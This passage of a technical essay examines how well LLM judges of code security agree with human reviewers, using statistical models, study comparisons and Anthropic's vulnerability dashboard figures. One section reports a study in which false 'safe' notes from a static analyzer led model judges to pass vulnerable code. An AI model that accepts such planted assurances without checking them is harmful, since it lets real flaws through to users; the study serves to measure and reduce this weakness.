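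*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a dataset in which six people rated how well 400 commit messages explained the reason for a change. By Krippendorff's alpha, the people's agreement with one another was 0.69 and GPT-4's agreement with their median rating was 0.75, so GPT-4 seemed to do better than the people. The paper then makes a fairer comparison by measuring each person's agreement with the median of the other five. On this measure the people scored 0.78, slightly above GPT-4.

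The formula (1 + p)/2 also holds for three reviewers who answer yes or no, with p as the average agreement between pairs. With four or more reviewers, a judge may be unable to reach the ceiling it gives. For example, if four reviewers split two against two, no answer can match more than half of them.

Severity ratings can have a much lower ceiling. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, a judge that gave each of the eight flaws its most common rating would have matched a randomly chosen participant only 55% of the time. No judge that gives each flaw a single rating could have done better against that panel, so a score of 50% would be close to the best possible.

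### What a judge that is always right would score

To reach 83% on RiskyPy, a judge must give the reviewers' answer whenever they agree, even when both are wrong. How often that happens isn't visible in the data, so estimating the score of a correct judge takes some assumptions. The simplest are that every program has a correct answer, that each reviewer gives it with the same probability a, and that one reviewer's mistakes have nothing to do with the other's. The two then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

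p = a² + (1 − a)²

With p = 0.66, a is about 0.78. (The equation has a second solution, 0.22. Agreement alone can't distinguish two fairly good reviewers from two who are usually wrong, so we also have to assume that they do better than a coin.)

A judge that is always right agrees with a reviewer whenever that reviewer is right, which is 78% of the time. The five-point gap between 78% and the ceiling of 83% comes from the programs that both reviewers get wrong, since (1 − 0.78)² is about 0.05.

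Now take a judge with accuracy j, whose mistakes are also independent of the reviewers'. It agrees with a reviewer when both are right or both are wrong, so its expected score is:

ja + (1 − j)(1 − a) = (1 − a) + j(2a − 1)

The same formula works for a majority-vote reference label if the majority's accuracy replaces a. A majority of three such reviewers is correct about 88% of the time, and a majority of five about 93%.

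| Judge's true accuracy | Score against one reviewer | Against a majority of three | Against a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| 80% | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| 90% | 73% | 80% | 84% |
| 95% | 75% | 84% | 89% |
| 100% | 78% | 88% | 93% |

A judge that makes one mistake in 20 scores only 75% against a single reviewer. Differences between judges also shrink, so that every ten points of true accuracy separating two judges becomes a gap of 10 × (2a − 1), or 5.7 points, in their scores. If both judges assess the same programs, detecting the smaller gap takes roughly three times as many programs. Against the majority vote of five reviewers, the gap is 8.6 points, so extra reviewers make a validation study more sensitive as well as more accurate, as long as their mistakes are independent.

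We can also solve the formula for the judge's accuracy, given its score. The RiskyPy judge's score of 73% would imply that it is right about 91% of the time, compared with 78% for the reviewers. This estimate is very sensitive to the reviewers' accuracy. The same score would imply a judge accuracy of 96% if the reviewers were right 75% of the time, but only 85% if they were right 83% of the time.

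*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a fuller version of this correction that treats missed problems and false alarms separately. The fuller version requires known human error rates and assumes that, for a given correct answer, the judge's answer is independent of the human's. RiskyPy's data include neither the error rates nor any evidence for that assumption.

### When reviewers differ in strictness

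The RiskyPy reviewers don't fit the simple model well. If they made random mistakes at the same rate, each would have said "secure" in about half of their disputes. The split was 15 to 2, and chance would produce a split that uneven only about once in 400 such studies.

Strictness explains the split much better. If it is the cause, most of the disputed programs are borderline cases, and who is wrong about them depends on the standard the study adopts. The judge is right 74% of the time if the first reviewer's answers are correct, and 72% of the time if the second reviewer's are. Both figures are far below the 91% that the model of random mistakes gives for the same 50 programs.

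A judge can also have an advantage over such reviewers just by being consistent and taking a position between them. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated this with two imaginary annotators. Each item was a number, and the annotators were more likely to answer yes to higher numbers. The researchers trained a simple model on 1,000 of the annotators' answers and tested it on 100 new items.

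When the annotators had identical standards, their average kappa with each other was only 0.16, because each answered partly at random. The model's kappa with them was about 0.35, because it always gave the more likely answer. The researchers then made one annotator more likely to say yes than the other. The model learned a threshold between the two, and the gap between its kappa and theirs grew, although it had no information that the annotators lacked. When the researchers gave the annotators information that the model lacked, the gap shrank and in some settings disappeared.

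RiskyPy's judge called 29 programs secure, almost as many as the more lenient reviewer did, but both reviewers had rejected four of those 29. A judge that assessed the programs as the reviewers did, but set its threshold between theirs, would also have rejected those four, so RiskyPy's judge is not simply a compromise between the two reviewers.

Recruiting more reviewers doesn't resolve a difference in strictness. If reviewers differ only in strictness, the majority answer follows the middle reviewer's standard, so a study that happens to recruit stricter people gets stricter reference labels. The expected scores in the table are too high for majority votes in this case, because they are based on the assumption that reviewers' mistakes cancel out.

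### When reviewers miss the same flaws

Shared mistakes are more dangerous than differences in strictness because they increase agreement. For example, 20 of 100 programs might contain a subtle flaw that no reviewer notices, while on the other 80 each reviewer is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two reviewers would then agree on about 92% of the programs, and the simple model would estimate their accuracy at 96% when it is actually 76%.

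Of the two judges tested, one is right about all 100 programs, and the other misses the same 20 flaws as the reviewers but is right about everything else.

| | True accuracy | Agreement with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that finds every flaw | 100% | 76% |
| Judge that misses the same 20 flaws | 80% | 96% |

The worse judge scores 96%, 20 points higher than the better one. The agreement ceiling, (1 + 0.92)/2, is also 96%, and only a judge that misses the flaws can reach it. Adding a third reviewer barely helps, because the majority of three is right 79% of the time and still calls all 20 flawed programs secure.

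The example is invented, but the password in the error log was a real case of this kind, and 32 of 33 uninstructed reviewers missed it. Judges may share some of these blind spots, because models learn about code partly from what people have written about it.

Asking several models for a verdict may not help either, because models can share habits that people don't have. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges and three human annotators scored legal reasoning. On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with one another more than the humans did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09). Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). The paper concludes that the judges follow a shared model pattern and not human judgment. However, the humans' disagreement probably explains some of the weak correlation, because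 the average of three people who agree so little is an unreliable standard for any judge.

Reviewers can also agree with each other while answering a different question from the one the study is meant to answer. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries of news articles. The judge's correlation with the three experts ranged from 0.43 to 0.61, depending on which quality was rated, but its correlation with the five crowdworkers never exceeded 0.07.

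The crowdworkers weren't answering at random, since each one's ratings correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four. Their ratings depended partly on which article was being summarized and hardly at all on which system wrote the summary, while the experts' ratings did distinguish between systems. Someone correcting only for random mistakes would have judged both panels reliable and missed that they were measuring different things.

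Narayanan does not establish why the panels differed, and their procedures differed as well as their backgrounds. But the same thing could easily happen with code. If every reviewer in a study blamed the called function and never the caller, they would agree closely, which would set a high ceiling for the judge. A judge that blamed callers would then score badly, even though its rule is also defensible.

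### How much 50 programs can show

Even if all the assumptions held, the RiskyPy sample would leave the numbers very uncertain. A rough 95% confidence interval for the reviewers' agreement runs from 52% to 78%, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 76% to 89%. Under the simple model, each reviewer's accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 87%.

The judge's lead is also uncertain. The judge agreed with the reviewers 73% of the time, and the reviewers agreed with each other 66% of the time, but the interval for that seven-point difference runs from about −5 to +19 points. In another sample of 50 programs, the reviewers might well have agreed with each other more often than with the judge.

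The most worrying result is that the judge passed 4 of the 18 programs that both reviewers called insecure. This is also the least precise result, as the true rate could plausibly be anything from 9% to 45%. At 9% the judge would be quite useful, but at 45% it would pass almost half of the code that both reviewers would reject.

### Can a judge be more accurate than its reviewers?

A judge can be more accurate than the reviewers who check it. It may recognise an obscure flaw that they have never seen, or read the last program as carefully as the first. But a judge scored against the reviewers' verdicts gets the same mark for finding a real flaw they missed as for reporting one that does not exist.

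The RiskyPy figures show how little we can learn about a judge's accuracy from its agreement with reviewers. If the reviewers were right about all 33 programs on which they agreed, the judge was right about 28 of those. Its accuracy on the full sample then depends on how many of the 17 disputes it judged correctly, and could be anywhere from 28 out of 50 (56%) to 45 out of 50 (90%). The reviewers' average accuracy would be 83% in either case, since exactly one of them was right in each dispute. The judge would have to be right in at least 14 of the 17 disputes to beat that average. The data show which reviewer it sided with in each dispute, but not which reviewer was right.

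*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) gives conditions under which agreement would be enough. Its method compares an upper bound on human accuracy with a lower bound on the model's. The upper bound assumes that when one reviewer is right, the other is at least as likely as usual to be right. The product of two reviewers' accuracies then can't exceed the share of items on which they agree. If the RiskyPy reviewers are equally accurate, each is right at most √0.66, or 81%, of the time.

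For the minimum, they assume that when a reviewer is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake. The model's accuracy is then at least as high as its rate of agreement with that reviewer. For the RiskyPy judge, this gives a minimum of 74%, ignoring sampling error. Since 74% is below 81%, the method can't certify that the judge is better than the reviewers. When two reviewers agree this rarely, even a judge at the ceiling of 83% would barely pass.

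Both assumptions held when the researchers tested them on pictures of coloured shapes, where people and models named the most common colour or shape and the correct answer could be computed. But the second assumption is likely to fail for subtle vulnerabilities. In the example with 20 hidden flaws, the judge that misses them repeats the reviewers' mistakes almost every time, so it agrees with the reviewers 96% of the time but is only 80% accurate. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* recommends collecting some correct answers, where possible, to check the assumptions.

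Claims that judges outperform people are least reliable on the items that people dispute most, yet they often rest on those items. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out that if two people disagree about an item, a third answer chosen at random can't agree with them any less than they agree with each other. In one of their datasets, five people and a model decided whether one sentence followed from another. The model appeared to match the people overall: Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 between the model and the majority answer, and 0.70 among the people. On the most disputed items, the model scored 0.37 and the people 0.04. On items where all five people agreed, and the answer was presumably clearest, the model scored only 0.83 and the people 1.00.

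He and colleagues tested this effect by using a human rater as the judge. On summaries of Java code that human raters disputed, GPT-4-turbo appeared to judge far better than the raters whether a summary covered the important content. They then used two of the three human ratings to decide which summaries counted as disputed and treated the third as the judge's. This human judge led the other two raters by 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, while GPT-4-turbo led them by 0.26 on the same summaries. GPT-4-turbo's apparent superiority came from selecting summaries on which the raters disagreed and then comparing the model with those same raters.

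To show that a judge is better than its reviewers, a study needs answers that don't come from the reviewers. In one of the papers that Boguslav and Cohen collected, software detected lies in data from real trials much better than the agreement between people would suggest. People detect deception only slightly better than chance, and researchers needed other evidence of who was lying to find that out. For code, an executable check can sometimes provide evidence independent of the reviewers. A successful attack on one of the four programs that the judge passed and both reviewers rejected would confirm that the judge had missed a vulnerability. Attacks on the 17 disputed programs might show which reviewer the judge should have sided with, at least where the reviewers disagreed about what the code does rather than how much risk is acceptable.

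## How well have judges matched reviewers so far?

The judges that researchers chose to rely on agreed with reviewers on 73% to 96% of items. Those near the top of that range generally had easier questions, on which reviewers also agreed with each other more often. A judge can also get a high score while making errors that cancel out, and its score may drop when the prompt or model version changes or when another tool gives it a misleading note.

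### Matching findings to known flaws

The 96% agreement comes from known-flaw matching. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* compared five ways of searching for vulnerabilities with a language model, including its own method, CREED. The judge, GPT-5.4, received each finding along with the CVE description, the fix and the programmer's message about the fix, and decided whether the finding was consistent with that evidence. Two PhD students in security labelled 50 random findings without seeing the judge's answers. They agreed with each other on all 50, and the judge agreed with them on 48.

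With only 50 findings, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's agreement rate runs from about 87% to 99%. Even the students' perfect score is compatible with a true agreement rate of 93%.

Most of the 50 findings were probably easy to reject. The five methods reported 912 findings and matched a known flaw 122 times, so a random sample of 50 would contain about seven matches, or a few more if several findings described the same flaw. With seven matches, a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the students on 43 findings (86%). Both of GPT-5.4's errors were matches that it rejected, so it would have missed two of the seven.

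These errors slightly affected the results. CREED was recorded as missing 11 of the 50 known vulnerabilities, but it had found two of them and the judge had wrongly rejected those findings, so its recall should have been 82%, not 78%. The researchers checked every match that the judge accepted and found only one false match. They could not check all of the roughly 790 rejections, so the published recall is more likely to be too low than too high.

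The researchers also inspected the first finding that CREED reported for each of the 50 functions. Of these, 23 matched the known flaw. Another 14, more than half of the remaining 27, described real vulnerabilities that the researchers had not expected. Developers had already patched 11 of those 14.

### Alert triage in CheckerBench

The largest of these validations with published counts comes from *CheckerBench*, in which agents write new rules for static analyzers. Its judge, Claude Opus 5, decides whether alerts from a new rule are false alarms, whether the agent worked carefully enough, and whether the rule captures the vulnerability it is meant to detect. Three annotators with backgrounds in computer science and software development labelled 200 items for each of these three decisions without seeing the judge's answers.

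The judge matched the majority of the annotators on 556 of the 600 items (93%), with a kappa of 0.852. Fleiss' kappa among the annotators was 0.872. Alert triage has the most direct bearing on security work, and adding up the counts for its 200 alerts gives:

| | Judge: real | Judge: false alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators: real | 144 | 5 | 149 |
| Annotators: false alarm | 7 | 44 | 51 |
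| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

The judge dismissed 5 of the 149 alerts that the annotators considered real, or 3% (confidence interval about 1% to 8%). Dismissing a real alert is the more dangerous error in triage. The result is good, but it depends on annotators whose security expertise the paper doesn't document.

The pooled kappa of 0.852 slightly overstates agreement with reviewers. The paper also reports kappa separately for each job and each of the two analyzers, and those six values range from 0.76 to 0.86 and average 0.82. Pooling raises kappa because the usual answer differs between jobs. Most alerts are real, while most rules and most agents' work are acceptable. A judge that ignored the code and always gave the most common answer for each job would have a kappa of zero within each job and 0.41 on the pooled data.

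Comparing the judge with a majority also favours it, but the counts allow a rough correction. Two annotators agreed 93.7% of the time on average. The judge's average agreement with a single annotator must be between 89.5% and 94.4%, depending on how many of its errors fell on items the annotators disputed. The judge could therefore agree with an annotator slightly more often than another annotator would, or noticeably less often.

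The lowest kappa, 0.76, was for deciding whether a rule for C or C++ captured the vulnerability. The annotators also agreed least with each other on this task (0.80). Of the three tasks, it probably requires the most understanding of security.

### One named weakness at a time

Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, trained a small model, VC-Judge, to assess code that other models had written. Each programming task in their benchmark, CoV-Eval, invites one particular type of vulnerability, and VC-Judge decides whether the program contains that type. This is easier than an open verdict because the judge knows what to look for. The researchers compared its answers with those of human experts on completed programs, on harder completions and on attempted repairs:

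| Judge or tool | Completions | Harder completions | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC-Judge | 78% | 74% | 78% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 71% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B, from which VC-Judge was trained | 57% | 68% | 58% |
| CodeQL | 63% | 71% | 56% |

VC-Judge has the highest score in each column, but some of its lead may come from training on the test answers. The percentages for ordinary completions are consistent with a sample of 216 programs, and the training data includes 216 completions from the same benchmark, labelled by three master's students. If these are the same programs, the 78% partly reflects memorization. The overlap is clearer for the repairs, because the training data includes the original vulnerable programs that the other models were given to repair, with their labels, though not the repaired versions.

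The harder completions may provide a cleaner comparison. On those, VC-Judge leads GPT-4-turbo by about 4 programs out of 240, which could easily be chance. All the models in this table are old, so current ones might do considerably better.

A judge asked about a single weakness can also miss others. About 8% of the programs that Mou and colleagues examined by hand had a type of vulnerability that the task was not designed to elicit. A judge that looked only for the named weakness would pass such a program, and a reviewer answering the same question would agree.

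### Judging what a script does

Some judges assess a written analysis of code rather than the code. *Evaluating LLM Judges in Cybersecurity Script Analysis*, a study from the ICLR machine learning conference, uses more than 1,000 clean and malicious scripts, each with a summary that experts prepared. One model summarizes a script, and several judges compare its summary with the experts'. Experts then assess the judges' evaluations.

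That last step differs from the validations above, in which reviewers answered before seeing the judge's evaluation. An expert who reads a well-argued evaluation may find it acceptable even if they would have written a different one. High expert ratings would therefore be weaker evidence than the same level of agreement between independent answers.

In *AutoMalDesc* (2025), six judges compared summaries from two versions of a script-analysis model. Three preferred the first version, as the human evaluators did, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 clearly preferred the second. *AutoMalDesc* suggests that the judges valued different qualities because both versions were usually accurate. This is plausible because the judges' instructions award points for precise terminology and natural language as well as for identifying what the script does. When both summaries are correct, a judge's disagreement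 with people may therefore reflect only a different preference in writing style.

### Better judges or easier questions?

The following table compares the main results and includes two from related areas of security. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) had a judge choose the better of two answers to security questions, and *SecRespond* (2026) had judges score how well AI agents responded to a break-in. "Not given" means the account of the validation doesn't include that figure.

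| Validation | Question | Judge | Sample | Reviewers | Reviewers with each other | Judge with reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiskyPy | Is this program vulnerable? | GPT-5.1 | 50 programs | Two software engineers | 66% | 73% |
| Mou and colleagues | Does it contain this weakness? | VC-Judge | About 700 programs | "Human experts" | Not given | 74% to 78% |
| *CheckerBench*, triage only | Is this alert real? | Claude Opus 5 | 200 alerts | Three people with computing backgrounds | 94% | 94% |
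| *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* | Does this finding match the known flaw? | GPT-5.4 | 50 findings | Two PhD students in security | 100% | 96% |
| *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* | Which answer is better? | o3 | Pairs of answers | Security experts | Not given | 80%, or over 90% with reference documents |
| *SecRespond* | How well did the agent meet this criterion? | Three models | 60 criteria, 10 attempts each | One security expert | Only one reviewer | Weighted kappa 0.94 |

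Agreement with the judge rises with agreement between reviewers. Better judges alone would not explain this pattern, because a judge's quality doesn't affect how often reviewers agree with each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 are also fairly closely related, so the difference between them seems too small to explain most of the 23-point gap in their scores.

The o3 result is more direct evidence because the judge stayed the same. o3 agreed with experts 80% of the time when it had only the question and the two answers, and over 90% of the time when the researchers added documents that experts had selected for the question. A CVE description and a fix probably help a judge of code similarly.

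*Trusting the Tool* gave models pairs of C and C++ functions, one vulnerable and one patched. Without hints, DeepSeek's non-reasoning model found 45% of the vulnerable versions and classified only 59% of all the functions correctly, when guessing would have been right about half the time. It did much better when asked to verify specific claims about the code, confirming 90% of true claims that a check existed and rejecting 76% of false ones. Narrow questions did not always help, though, as it also rejected 45% of true warnings.

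The choice of judge matters, since GPT-4-turbo agreed with Mou and colleagues' experts far more often than the untrained Llama model did on the same completions. But for open verdicts, the reference labels limit how high even an excellent judge can score. VulValidate's agent, which could run the code, agreed with earlier human labels on only 68% to 78% of functions.

None of the validations in the table covers severity ratings. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, the best possible judge would have matched a randomly chosen participant only 55% of the time, so a good judge of severity could agree with reviewers much less often than a mediocre judge of known flaws.

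The reviewers are another weakness. Only the papers in the last two rows describe their reviewers as security experts, and neither study is about code. Among the studies of code, the two PhD students have the best-documented security training. In *SecRespond*, an impressive 98% of the judges' scores were within a point of the expert's, but the study used only one expert, so we can't tell how closely another would have agreed.

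### A correct total with wrong answers

Benchmarks often report only the share of programs that are secure, and a judge can get that share almost exactly right while being wrong about many of the programs. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), a doctoral student and a master's student, supervised by a faculty expert, reviewed 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o and found 61% secure. Semgrep, a widely used static analyzer, classified 60% as secure, but it was right about only 65% of the individual programs.

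The paper's figures for precision and recall allow an approximate reconstruction:

| | Semgrep: vulnerable | Semgrep: secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers: vulnerable | 226 | 195 | 421 |
| Reviewers: secure | 206 | 453 | 659 |
| Total | 432 | 648 | 1,080 |

Semgrep missed about 195 vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged about 206 secure ones, so the total number it flagged was close to the number that were vulnerable. The table implies that Semgrep was right 63% of the time, slightly below the stated 65%. Calling every program secure would have been right 61% of the time. Semgrep's kappa is only about 0.25.

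CodeQL's total was much worse because it called 80% of the programs secure. The text gives its accuracy as 61%, but its precision and recall imply about 68%. If 68% is correct, CodeQL was right more often despite its worse total.

Semgrep's errors cancelled out in the total because of the particular mix of programs in this sample, so the tool could mislead even a benchmark that reports only the total. If a new way of prompting GPT-4o reduced the share of vulnerable programs from 39% to 29%, and Semgrep's error rates stayed the same, that 10-point improvement would lower the share that Semgrep flagged by only about 2 points.

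The students' labels cover only the weakness that each task was designed to test. Their kappa was 0.94, but the second reviewer checked only 108 programs, one for each task. Only one student labeled the other 972, though this is less worrying than it would be for open verdicts because each label answers a narrow question.

A language model judge can also match the experts' total while disagreeing with them on many individual programs. On Mou and colleagues' harder completions, GPT-4-turbo called as many programs secure as the human experts did, yet it disagreed with them on about 66 of 240. Because the totals were equal, the disagreements must have split evenly, with about 33 programs passed only by GPT-4-turbo and about 33 only by the experts. The RiskyPy judge's total was within two points of one reviewer's, even though they disagreed on 13 of the 50 programs.

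### Judges that believe reassuring notes

Judges often receive a static analyzer's output along with the code. *Trusting the Tool* tested the effect of incorrect output and found that models were much more likely to accept a false claim that code was safe than a false claim that it was dangerous.

The researchers built an analyzer that writes notes about risky operations, such as whether the program checks a number before using it to read from an array. They then had models audit the same functions under six conditions:

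- no notes
- all the true notes
- only true notes about the operations that the fix affected
- only true notes about other operations
- false assurances, which claimed that a missing check existed in the vulnerable version
- false alarms, which claimed that the patched version lacked a necessary check.

The models could have detected the false notes by reading the function. According to one false assurance, line 12 checked whether a number was negative, but the line only returned an error code.

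True notes hardly helped. Showing all of them raised accuracy by about 2 points, which could be chance. To measure the effect of false notes, the researchers compared them with true notes about the same operations:

| Model | Vulnerable code found, with true notes and then false assurances | Patched code cleared, with true notes and then false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, no reasoning | 75%, then 64% | 67%, then 79% |
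| The same DeepSeek model, with reasoning | 87%, then 90% | 37%, then 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 97%, then 83% | 29%, then 32% |
| Qwen Plus | 88%, then 87% | 31%, then 39% |

The fall from 75% to 64% is unlikely to be chance. The similar fall for V4 Pro is less certain because it is based on only 29 functions. False alarms did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy, and they made two of these four models more accurate. The models seem to have looked for the check that was supposedly missing, found it, and concluded that the code was safe.

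The researchers then recorded a prediction and tested it on seven more models. In four of them, false assurances significantly reduced vulnerability detection, by 13 to 19 points. Across all seven, false assurances moved verdicts toward their claim by 16 points more than false alarms did (confidence interval 10 to 24).

Judges may have missed some of these vulnerabilities because they lost a useful hint. The true notes about a vulnerable function warned of the missing check, and the false assurances replaced that warning. The comparison therefore shows how much worse a judge does when its analyzer is wrong instead of right, but it doesn't isolate the effect of believing a false note.

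The models' written answers suggest that they often failed to check claims. DeepSeek's non-reasoning model disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. When the researchers asked it directly to check each claim, it refuted the two kinds almost equally often (79% and 76%), so it could usually recognize a false assurance but seldom checked for one unless asked.

This suggests a remedy, which the researchers tested on 300 new pairs of functions. They had the model check each note in a separate step, then showed it which notes the code contradicted. Detection in the presence of false assurances rose from 54% to 66%. For Qwen Plus, it rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. An earlier remedy, which reworded the assurances as claims to verify, raised detection by 18 points on the functions used to select it but by only about 8 points on new ones, which could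 also be chance.

The result is fairly reassuring for alert triage, because the judge there receives alarms, which models tend to check. The risk is greater when an analyzer's notes mark a value as safe or a piece of code as unreachable by an attacker. If the notes in a validation sample happen to be correct, the judge's agreement with reviewers will not show whether the judge checks such notes.

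### Do judges favour their own model family?

The evidence that judges overrate code or reports from their own model family is weaker than commonly believed, and most of it does not concern code. Researchers often worry about this bias, which is why the code-auditing study used a GPT judge for findings from Claude.

A model may prefer its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026) tested this by comparing a judge's votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's. After they corrected for this, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant. But those examples accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference, so the correction mainly removed small effects.

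Language model judges' scores may depend more on who they are told wrote something than on who actually wrote it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models assess sets of story requirements, which carry no trace of a model's writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know which model had chosen a set. When the sets were labelled, judges raised the scores of those labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's, whether or not the labels were true.

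*Structured but Fragile* (2026) found no such effect for plans to defend computer networks. The researchers swapped the names on plans from four models, so that Claude, for example, was given ChatGPT's plan labeled as its own. Across 108 comparisons, the average change in score was 0.0. Shifts in opposite directions could cancel out in an average over four judges, but the result is still evidence against a large shared bias. *SecRespond* also found that its judges differed mainly in strictness and that none gave noticeably higher scores to models from its own family.

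Code may be a special case, because a model that doesn't recognize a vulnerability is likely to write it and then approve the code that contains it. Mou and colleagues asked 20 models to find vulnerabilities in programs they had written. Sixteen found a smaller share of the vulnerabilities in their own programs than in the benchmark's existing ones. GPT-4o found almost 100% in the existing programs and 63% in its own.

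This does not show favouritism, because the new and existing programs were different. Of the existing programs, 90% were vulnerable, so a model that flagged nearly everything would have done well on them. VC-Judge also appears to have supplied the labels for the new programs. A fair test would have several models assess their own and each other's code against the same reference labels. But a company that has a model check code the model wrote will miss flaws whether the cause is bias or ignorance. A judge from another model family helps only if it recognizes flaws that the first model misses.

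### Prompts, settings and versions

Small changes to a judge can greatly alter how strict it is. VC-Judge's agreement with human experts on repaired programs was 78% with its usual prompt, but fell to 60% when the researchers added worked examples. The share of programs it rated secure rose from about 4 percentage points below the experts' share to 39 points above it.

The prompt can also change how much better one judge looks than another. In Mou and colleagues' main comparison, VC-Judge led GPT-4o by 18 programs on the 240 repairs, but only GPT-4o had to explain its answers. When neither had to explain, the lead was 4 programs.

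Turning on reasoning had a similarly large effect in *Trusting the Tool*. Without notes, DeepSeek's model called 36% of the functions vulnerable with reasoning off and 69% with it on. Half of the functions were vulnerable, and the model was right a little under 60% of the time in both cases.

Successive versions of a model can differ just as much. Kimi K2.6 called most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes, so false assurances had little effect on it. They reduced Kimi K3's detection of vulnerabilities by 19 points. A team that had tested K2.6 and then upgraded to K3 would have introduced a weakness that its validation had not found.

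Results for the same version can also vary between samples. With false assurances, Qwen Plus's detection rate fell by only 1 point on the first set of functions but by 11 points on a later set.

Agreement with reviewers does not show whether a judge would give the same answer twice. *CheckerBench*, for example, keeps the judge's first valid decision at each stage. Measuring consistency requires a separate test that gives the judge the same code again with the same prompt and settings.

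## What happens when a model, a security firm and a maintainer assess the same finding?

Models, security firms and maintainers usually reach the same conclusion about whether a bug is real, but often differ on whether it is a vulnerability and how serious it is. In November 2026 the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program, assessed 45 vulnerability reports from Anthropic's Claude models. They found a real problem in 41 but accepted only five as vulnerabilities. Security firms working with Anthropic have confirmed 94% of the Claude findings they reviewed, but their definition of a vulnerability is broader than curl's.

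These figures come from ordinary security work, not a validation study. Claude both finds the bugs and rates them, and nobody drew a random sample. But the records cover far more items than any of the judge validations described so far, and security professionals or the code's maintainers check Claude's answers.

### From candidate to fix

Anthropic (2026) runs a public dashboard that tracks what happens to the vulnerabilities Claude finds in open-source software. Much of the work uses Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes the first steps. Claude reads a project's code, runs the program to check suspected bugs, and writes a report with a demonstration of the bug. A final Claude agent then checks whether the bug is "real and interesting", which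 removes trivial ones.

Anthropic passes some candidates to one of six outside security firms. The firm reproduces the bug, decides whether it is real, rates its severity and writes a report for the project's maintainers. Other findings go straight to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them. The dashboard gives these totals for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
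|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The 94.2% therefore doesn't apply to most of what maintainers received, because 63% of the reports had not been through an outside firm.

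A finding can have up to three severity ratings, defined in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Claude rates the finding when first analysing it, before any outside review. The security firm adds its own rating during triage. The maintainer's rating usually comes from a published security advisory, and many findings don't have one.

### What "confirmed" includes

Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed if the firm decides the bug is real, even if somebody had already reported it. It also counts findings marked "won't fix", meaning the maintainer is unlikely to address the bug, perhaps because the affected code is rarely reachable or because exploiting the bug requires an attacker the project doesn't try to defend against. The dashboard doesn't show how many of the 6,009 findings fall into either group.

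"Won't fix" is a form of disagreement, although it counts as a success for Claude in the statistics. The firm and the maintainer may agree on what the code does and still differ on whether anyone needs protection from it. The label is also partly a forecast, since the firm often has to assign it before the maintainer has seen the report. Anthropic says it relies on the firms' verdicts because it learns the maintainers' plans only later, and it calls the number of true positives "one proxy for impact".

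Anthropic prioritizes bugs that look high or critical in severity, so the reviewed findings are not a random sample, and the 31,590 candidates without an outside review probably differ from them. Carlini and colleagues also concentrated on memory errors, partly because AddressSanitizer makes them easy to verify, and all 112 bugs that an earlier Claude model reported in Firefox turned out to be real. A missing permission check causes no crash, so a high confirmation rate for memory errors is weak evidence of how often reports of such flaws are correct.

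The confirmation rate has also risen, and new reviews can't fully explain the increase. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the totals for 26 August as 5,008 reviewed and 4,576 confirmed, or 91.4%. By November, reviews had increased by 1,368 and confirmations by 1,433, so somebody must have reversed or removed at least 65 earlier rejections. There may be a good reason, such as firms correcting their mistakes, but Anthropic's notes on the November update don't mention it.

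### Why the severity results differ

Anthropic has published three comparisons between Claude's severity ratings and those of human reviewers. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors chose the same severity level as Claude for 89% of 198 reviewed reports and were within one level for 98%.

The May results look much worse. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update on its programme to secure critical software, reports that reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical in severity. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

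The April and May figures measure different things. The May figure counts a false finding as a failure, while a comparison of severity ratings normally leaves false findings out. Excluding them raises the share that stayed high or critical to 69%. That share also includes any finding that dropped from critical to high, so exact agreement on these findings can't have been above 69%. The April figure of 89% has a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 93%, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

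The third comparison, on the November dashboard, covers 1,868 findings:

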